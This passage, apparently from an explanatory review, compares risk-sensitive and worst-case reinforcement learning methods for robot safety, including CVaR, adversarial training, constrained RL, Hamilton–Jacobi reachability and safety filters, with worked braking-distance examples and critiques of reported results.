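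$$c(\alpha) = \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. It gives 0 at $\alpha = 1$, about 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.67 at 0.01. Tang and colleagues print $\varphi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$ instead, which ranges only from 0.29 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.80 near zero. If their program used the printed formula, its settings covered true levels from about 0.84 down to 0.5. The results would still show that a single network can learn different degrees of caution, but a designer couldn't copy the $\alpha$ values to another method.

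### Comparing every level at once

Another approach avoids choosing $\alpha$ by comparing policies at all levels. One policy has *second-order stochastic dominance* over another if its CVaR is at least as high at every $\alpha$. An equivalent test uses the average shortfall below a threshold $z$, where $X$ is the return of the first policy and $Y$ that of the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X, 0)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - Y, 0)\big] \quad \text{for every } z$$

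Often neither policy dominates the other. In the ten-return example, the short route has the better mean, but the detour has the better worst tenth. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a policy that no other policy dominates by more than a small margin. Many policies may meet this condition, and it doesn't rank them.

Cen and colleagues tested their method on a modified cliff grid, where a fall earns −1, the goal earns +1 and either ends the run. They tuned the discount factor and the rate of random moves until the risky and the safe route had similar average returns. Their method's policy averaged 0.484, and the policy from REINFORCE, a standard method that maximises average return, averaged 0.479. Their plot of the returns shows that REINFORCE's policy fell more often, but they don't give fall rates.

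When routes have nearly equal average returns, a method that maximizes only the mean does not favor the safer one, as with Q-learning in the Puddle World. In the cliff test, taking the safe route barely lowers the average return, so the test doesn't measure how much average return the dominance method would lose on a grid where the safe route is clearly slower.

### When the attack rate is wrong

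A designer who uses $\kappa$ needs to estimate how often the robot will lose control. Klima and colleagues assumed a perfect estimate in their tests at attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, but their policies trained at $\kappa = 0.1$ also beat the ordinary methods in most cases when the true probability was somewhat different.

This shows tolerance to moderate errors. The true probabilities were all fairly high and close to 0.1, so the test doesn't cover a robot trained for a takeover probability of 0.1 that faces one of 0.001. The test also compares the policies with ordinary methods, not with a worst-case policy trained at the correct $\kappa$, so it doesn't measure how much the error itself reduces performance.

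The cliff grid gives a rough idea of how much is lost by training with the wrong $\kappa$. A robot trained at $\kappa = 0.1$ should take the top row, which loses 4 points compared with the edge route if no takeovers ever happen. A robot trained at $\kappa = 0.001$ stays at the edge, which loses at least 49 points compared with the top row if the true rate is 0.05. Overestimating $\kappa$ therefore loses far fewer points here than underestimating it. This isn't true everywhere, since too high a $\kappa$ made the robot on the narrow ledge jump off, and Hopper's performance peaked at a $\kappa$ between 0.1 and 0.15.

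Klima and colleagues assume that the designer knows roughly who might take control and how often. The designer can estimate the rate of random faults from past records, but rare faults require long records. To show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 0.002, the rate above which the detour is worthwhile, a designer needs about 1,500 moves without a fault. Past records are much less useful for predicting an attacker, who may strike for the first time after the robot is in use.

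### Changing the pressure during training

Fixing the adversary's strength can be wrong for part of the training, since the adversary may stop a robot from learning the task at all, as happened with the simulated pendulums. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adjusts the strength based on how far the adversary's action is from the robot's.

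Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, adjust the probability of an attack instead. They first train a simulated legged robot on recorded data without faults, then continue training while attacks harmfully alter its joint torques with some probability. One schedule raises this probability steadily, and another adjusts it according to the robot's recent performance. The steady schedule reduced performance when there were no attacks, and the adaptive one reduced it less. Robustness was highest when the attacks in training matched those in the test, so designers still need to know what kind of fault to expect, even with an adaptive schedule.

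*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, a method that varies the adversary's strength by state. It penalizes the adversary when the robot is already in a risky state, for example when a walker's torso is too low. Pushing a robot that is about to fall teaches it little, because it will probably fall whatever it does. On Walker-Run, a simulated running task, weakening the adversary in risky states gave higher returns than leaving it unchanged, while strengthening it there made training unstable.

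After training, Wu and colleagues froze each robot and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five training runs. RARL is the 2017 method with outside forces, and QARL is a later version that changes how rational the adversary is as training proceeds:

| Task | RACER | QARL | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 300 ± 47 | 254 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
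| Hopper-Stand | 190 ± 191 | 145 ± 196 | 153 ± 112 |
| Cheetah-Run | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 | 268 ± 52 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 499 ± 0.3 | 498 ± 0.6 | 498 ± 1.2 |

RACER's return was 18% higher than QARL's on Walker-Run and 31% higher on Hopper-Stand. Results varied widely across only five runs, so the Walker-Run gain is suggestive and the Hopper-Stand gain could easily be chance. RACER uses a gentler adversary and also discourages its two critics from disagreeing. Removing either change made the results worse, so the gains don't come from the gentler adversary alone. The adversary applies outside forces, as in RARL, so the results are only indirect evidence about action perturbations.

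### Changing the caution while the robot moves

Other methods change the degree of caution after training. Wang, Kim and colleagues train a robot to move through crowds, where the uncertainty comes from how people will move, not from the robot's own actions. They explain that with a fixed CVaR level, a cautious robot may have no permitted move in a dense crowd, while a bolder one makes progress but is less safe. Their network outputs a risk level, a safety margin and a preferred command for the current situation. A separate calculation then finds the command closest to the preferred one that satisfies the CVaR limit. They report that their method had the best overall combination of safety and performance among those they compared, including in conditions that differed from training.

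Two earlier navigation methods use rules to adjust the CVaR level, one based on the spread of the worst predicted returns and the other on the distance to obstacles. The distance rule makes the robot more cautious near a hazard, whereas RACER's adversary becomes weaker there. RACER and the distance rule are compatible because RACER changes how hard the training is, while the rule changes which action the trained robot takes.

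*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) criticises such rules because a designer has to decide in advance how each signal maps to a risk level, and the signal may miss a danger that the robot can't observe. Its proposed method evaluates each action under a set of ways to weight good and bad outcomes, so that the choice is robust across the set. The designer has to decide how wide the set should be instead of picking a single $\alpha$.

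## Worst-case planning for safety only

Setting an adversary strength or a CVaR level changes how a robot values its whole return, including rewards unrelated to danger. The robot may then give up reward far from any hazard, or stall like the one that never reached the gold. The alternative is to judge hazards by the worst case and leave the rest of the task to ordinary optimisation. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) formulate this as optimising task performance only over policies that never fail under any permitted disturbance. The task objective and the safety condition can use different models of uncertainty, so the objective may be an average over likely conditions while the safety condition covers the worst ones.

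### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning also separates safety from reward, but it judges both by averages. The learner receives a cost for each unsafe event, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the average total:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the average return and $J_c$ the average cost. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit on $J_c$ is 0.05. A policy that crashes in 4% of runs has an average cost of 0.04, so it meets the limit. If its average return is 100 and the best crash-free policy's is 95, it is the correct solution of the two.

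Many methods turn the limit into a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost and solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The penalty weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This works like Geibel and Wysotzki's penalty for entering an error state, except that the learner itself finds the size of the penalty. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that an average spreads the danger of one moment over the whole run. A car has to keep its distance from other vehicles at every moment, because one lapse can cause a collision.

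In principle, a limit of zero would remove this objection. Hsu and colleagues point out that allowing no probability of failure is equivalent to planning for the worst case, provided the noise in the model can produce every permitted disturbance. But a learner estimates its average cost from a limited number of runs. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash, which would give it a measured cost of zero.

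### How far a braking vehicle must stay from a wall

Worst-case safety starts from a *safety margin* $g(s)$, a number that is negative in hazardous states and zero or positive elsewhere. For a vehicle driving towards a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall in metres.

The safe set contains only the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever under every permitted disturbance. A state can have a positive margin and still be outside this set. For example, a vehicle travelling at 4 m/s with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop, so if it is 3 m from the wall, it can't avoid hitting it.

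Now suppose an adversary can push the vehicle towards the wall. At speed $v$, with brakes of strength $b$ and a push of at most $w$, the vehicle needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2(b-w)}$$

A push of 1 m/s² halves the effective braking and doubles the distance:

| Strongest push | Braking that remains | Distance needed at 4 m/s | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 m/s² | 4 m | 1 m |
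| 0.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 5.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 8 m | 2 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 16 m | 4 m |
| 2 m/s² | none | no distance is enough | no distance is enough |

The assumed push determines how much room the vehicle leaves. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 m/s² adds 8 m at the higher speed, and if the push is as strong as the brakes, no distance is safe for a moving vehicle. A random push that is as often backwards as forwards and changes many times a second would mostly cancel out, so the vehicle would stop in about 4 m. Planning for the average would leave about half as much room as planning for a constant push of 1 m/s².

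This calculation doesn't include the penalty for a crash. On the cliff grid, cutting the penalty for a fall from 100 to 10 made the edge route worthwhile at much higher attack rates. Here, however, the vehicle needs 8 m whether the wall is brick or cardboard, so the designer has to decide which collisions count as failures.

A blended action adversary has the same effect as a push. If the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², an adversary with $\kappa = 0.25$ reduces full braking to 1 m/s², so the vehicle needs 8 m to stop. At $\kappa = 0.5$ it can't stop.

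The probabilistic adversary is harder to include because it may take over any number of times in a row. On the cliff grid, three takeovers can make a robot fall even from the top row. That sequence is unlikely at a small $\kappa$ but still possible, so no cell outside the goal is safe in the strict sense. The designer has to rule out some sequences or accept a small probability of failure. For example, if the adversary could never act twice in a row, a robot in the middle of the second row above the cliff would be safe, since it would have one move to get away after a push to the edge.

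### Recording the closest approach

The braking distance has a simple formula, but most machines need a learned estimate of the safe set. Control engineers compute such sets with *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis*, which treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller tries to keep the margin large and the disturbance tries to make it small:

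$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_a \min_d V(s')\Big\}$$

where $d$ is the disturbance and $s'$ the next state. The outer minimum compares the present margin with the smallest one still to come. For a vehicle 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with a push of up to 1 m/s², the value is 2, because the vehicle can stop 2 m short. At 8 m the value is 0, which marks the boundary of the safe set.

Adding up margins would give a different ranking. Suppose one drive has margins of 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5 m, and another has margins of 6, 6, −1, 6 and 6 m, where the negative margin is a collision. The second drive has the higher total, 23 m against 17 m, but the lower safety value, −1 m against 1 m. Because the safety value is the smallest margin, time at a comfortable distance can't make up for one failure, and several close passes count no more than the closest one.

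This backup can't be used for learning as it stands, because it may have many solutions. A vehicle parked 5 m from the wall stays in the same state, so its value must satisfy $V = \min\{5, V\}$, which any number up to 5 does. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, add a discount factor:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_a \min_d V(s')\Big\}$$

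For the parked vehicle, the only solution is now 5. Repeated backups now converge, as they do in discounted Q-learning.

The discount also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose a vehicle has a margin of 4 m for $n$ more steps before an unavoidable crash, after which its margin stays at −1 m. Its discounted value is $4 - 5\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is negative only in the last two steps before the crash, so earlier states look safe when they are not. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it becomes negative 22 steps before the crash. The discount factor therefore has to be close to 1 for a machine that needs many steps to stop.

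The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the discounted solution as a good approximation of the reachability value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a backup that converges and preserves the original meaning of the reachability value, and reports boundaries that agree closely with conventional numerical solutions.

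Exact grid methods can usually compute safe sets only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. Fisac and colleagues used learning to find safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18. They checked the results for smaller systems against analytic and numerical solutions. For larger systems, the learned boundary may be wrong, so the guarantee that comes with an exact safe set no longer applies.

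### Filters that override the task policy

The simplest use of a safety value is a *safety filter*. A task policy controls the machine without accounting for safety, and the filter checks each command. The filter lets commands through in the interior of the safe set and, at the boundary, replaces them with the action that has the highest safety value. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a test of this idea on a physical quadrotor. The quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, and it retreated from a strong disturbance introduced during flight.

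Such a filter leaves the task policy as free as possible, but it acts at the last moment and brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the task policy keeps driving towards the wall at 4 m/s and the filter is designed for a worst-case push of 1 m/s². The filter does nothing until the vehicle is 8 m away, then brakes fully. If no push comes, the vehicle slows faster than it would in the worst case and is soon back inside the safe set. The filter then releases the brakes, the task policy accelerates, and the filter brakes again.

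Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, measured the effect on 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove with a last-moment filter, one with a smoother filter and one without help. The smoother filter finds the command closest to the driver's own that satisfies

$$Q(s,a) \ge c\,V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the safety value after action $a$ and $c$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With $c = 0.9$ and a safety value of 2 m, for example, the next command must leave at least 1.8 m. The filter therefore begins to slow the car's approach well before the value reaches zero.

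The smoother filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter, during 30.3% of the session compared with 19.7%, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller, 0.184 compared with 0.305. Drivers felt more in control with the smoother filter, and the car moved less jerkily. It also reduced failures compared with driving unaided, but the two filters' failure rates did not differ significantly.

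The choice of disturbance can also make a task impossible. In the race, treating the opposing car as an adversary that might swerve at any moment would have ruled out driving side by side, and therefore overtaking. Oh and colleagues did not treat it that way, and accepted that the filter could not guarantee that there would be no collisions.

On a real machine, a filter also has to allow for delay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists requirements that include up-to-date state estimates, enough time to switch controllers and rules for handing back control. At 4 m/s, a quarter-second delay adds a metre to the distance the vehicle needs.

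### Learning the task and the safe set together

A filter can only correct a task policy that has already made its plans. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two during learning. Their method keeps two value functions. The *safety value* $Y$ applies the closest-approach backup to the policy the learner currently has. The *joint value* $Q$ adds up rewards, but with the safety value as a cap:

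$$Q(s,a,d) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\Big\{r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\min_{d'} Q(s',a',d')\big],\; Y(s,a,d)\Big\}$$

The robot picks the action with the highest joint value under the worst disturbance. An action that leads to failure has a negative safety value, so the cap keeps its joint value low however much reward it would earn.

The cap must not interfere with choices between safe actions. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a large number $K$. In the following example, each action's score is the lower of its task value and its scaled safety value, ignoring the discount and the first term of the backup:

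| Action | Task value | Safety value | Score at K = 100 | Score at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and unsafe | 50 | −0.2 | −20 | −200 |
| Close but safe | 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| Further away | 20 | 0.3 | 20 | 20 |

The robot rejects the unsafe action in both settings. At $K = 100$, however, the cap also makes it stay further away than necessary, which loses 10 points of task value. At $K = 1{,}000$, it picks the best safe action.

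The task part of this backup also takes a minimum over disturbances, so the robot plans for the worst case in task return as well as in how close it comes to failure. Hsu and colleagues' formulation would allow the task part to average over likely disturbances instead, but Rao and colleagues' method doesn't do this.

A change in the joint value function can alter the policy, which alters the safety value function, which in turn alters the joint value function. Even a tiny change can switch the robot from one action to another, so the combined backup need not be a contraction, although each half is a contraction when the other stays fixed. The learner therefore updates the safety value in larger steps, so that it keeps up with a slowly changing policy.

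For finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, Rao and colleagues prove that learning approaches policies that stay in the safe set for ever, against every disturbance sequence, and earn the highest worst-case return possible there. The proof requires the values to stay bounded and to come close enough to a safe configuration during learning. It also requires $K$ to be at least

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

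where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies has in the safe set. With rewards up to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 10,100. If a safe policy can touch the boundary, $\delta$ is zero and no finite $K$ is large enough for this theorem.

The proof also assumes that the learned safety values are clearly negative for every action that could leave the safe set under some disturbance, which is harder to check. It needs this assumption because the safety backup takes the worst case over disturbances but averages over any remaining randomness in the next state. An action that leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01 therefore averages 0.98 and looks safe. The assumption is reasonable if the adversary controls all the uncertainty, but not if the robot also has random faults. The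 guarantee also covers only the policy that learning converges to, so the robot may fail during training.

### Exact values and simulated robots

Rao and colleagues first tested the method on a small problem without disturbances. An object moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the highest reward is at 1.2, just outside the permitted range. The object therefore has to approach the boundary and brake in time. The problem has about 60,000 states, few enough to compute every value exactly.

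None of the methods left the safe range. The last-moment filter fell short of the best safe return by 0.452 on average, and a simple rule that chose the safe action with the highest task value fell short by 0.301. The joint method matched the best return at $K = 20{,}000$, but fell short by 0.541 at $K = 10{,}000$ and by 5.6 at $K = 1{,}000$. With exact values, filtering worked well, and the joint method was better only with a very large $K$.

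For larger tasks, Rao and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and called the method JointSAC. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot's torso, so the results apply to action perturbations only by analogy. In three tasks, failure meant losing balance. In the other eight, the robot also had to stay below a speed limit, even though going faster earned more reward.

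The baselines were a last-moment safety filter and three constrained methods with a cost limit of zero. Two of these, PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, use an adjustable price on violations, and the third, PCPO, projects each new policy back towards the permitted set. All the constrained methods trained against an adversary too. The table gives average return followed by average cost for six of the tasks, where each time step in violation costs 1. Every figure covers 300 test runs for each of five trained policies:

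| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| InvertedPendulum | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941 / 0 | 674 / 0.05 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,783 / 0 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
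| Walker2d, speed limit | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |

JointSAC had an average cost of 0.03 or less on all 11 tasks. On Hopper, where a fall ends the run, a cost of 0.03 means about three falls in 100 runs, while the filter had none. JointSAC got more reward than the filter on every task except InvertedPendulum, where JointSAC, the filter and SAC-Lagrangian all scored within a point of 1,000 without violations. On four other tasks, a Lagrangian method got more reward than JointSAC but had more violations. PCPO got less reward than JointSAC on every task and walked backwards on Ant.

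The average of 152.87 for HalfCheetah may come almost entirely from one very bad policy. The standard deviation over the five trained policies is 341, which is about what one such policy and four nearly perfect ones would produce. An average over so few policies is weak evidence of how often training goes wrong.

The training curves show the same pattern as the final tests. On the speed-limit tasks, JointSAC's return rose steadily while its cost stayed near zero, and the constrained methods varied more between training runs. JointSAC's cost stayed near zero on only two of the three balancing tasks.

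Some of this success comes from tuning. For each task, Rao and colleagues chose the largest $K$ that caused no violations or instability, with values from 200 to 1,200. Larger values generally raised returns but could destabilise training, as on Walker2d. The researchers also chose pushes just below the strength at which every method had many violations. All returns were measured with the adversary present, so they don't show how much return without the adversary was lost by planning task rewards for the worst case too.

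### A separate emergency controller

Lin and colleagues use the worst case only for safety and the average for task return. Their robot combines a regular controller, which picks actions to minimise the average task cost, with an emergency controller, which picks actions to keep the robot out of hazardous states. The emergency controller treats the regular controller as an adversary, planning as if the regular controller will choose the most dangerous action available.

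The method measures safety by how fast the probability of survival shrinks over a long run. If a robot has a 1% chance of failing at each step, its survival probability is multiplied by 0.99 per step and falls to about 37% after 100 steps. The emergency controller is designed to bring this factor as close to 1 as possible. Lin and colleagues call the approach *risk-sensitive* because it multiplies survival probabilities along a run instead of averaging costs. As a result, a long series of safe steps can't compensate for one step on which failure is certain.

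The regular controller then learns the lowest average cost in a modified task, which describes how the robot would move if it stayed safe indefinitely. As in Rao and colleagues' method, the safety part learns faster than the task part. The emergency controller switches to another action only if the improvement exceeds a set threshold, which prevents it from alternating between nearly equal choices.

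The first test, GridWorld, is a 5-by-5 grid with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal. The regular controller chooses a direction, and the emergency controller chooses between two modes. In Normal mode, the robot moves as intended 70% of the time and may slip into a hazard. In Shield mode, it moves as intended only 60% of the time, but it stays where it is if a move would take it into a hazard.

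The second test uses CarGoal, a simulated driving task, modeled with 169 safe states and one unsafe state. The car must get past a row of hazards to reach the goal, and Shield again blocks moves into the hazards. Lin and colleagues compared their method with RCRL and RESPO, two Lagrangian methods that use reachability to judge safety. They trained each method 100 times on each task, with the same two modes available.

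In the final tests, which lasted at most 60 decisions and included no exploration, Lin and colleagues' method had a violation probability of zero on both tasks. It also reached the goal more often than RCRL and RESPO, which had high violation probabilities. The baselines optimised discounted costs instead of average cost, so the methods differed in more than their treatment of safety.

Zero violations was attainable because the designers had built a perfectly safe mode into both tasks. The emergency controller only had to learn when to use it, not how to avoid a hazard. A braking vehicle has no such mode once it is too close to the wall, so its controller would have to learn to act several seconds earlier.

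The theory covers GridWorld but not CarGoal. It assumes that the robot can eventually get from any safe state to any other, whatever policies the two controllers follow. Random slips make this true in GridWorld. In CarGoal, some safe states can't be reached from others under certain policies, so the car's perfect record is an experimental result without a convergence proof. The proof for the task part also assumes that its values stay bounded. The safety guarantee applies to the final policy without exploration, not to training or to a policy taken from an unfinished run.

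The theory also requires every action in every safe state to have some chance of keeping the robot safe. The standard cliff grid fails this condition, since a step down from the edge always ends in a fall.
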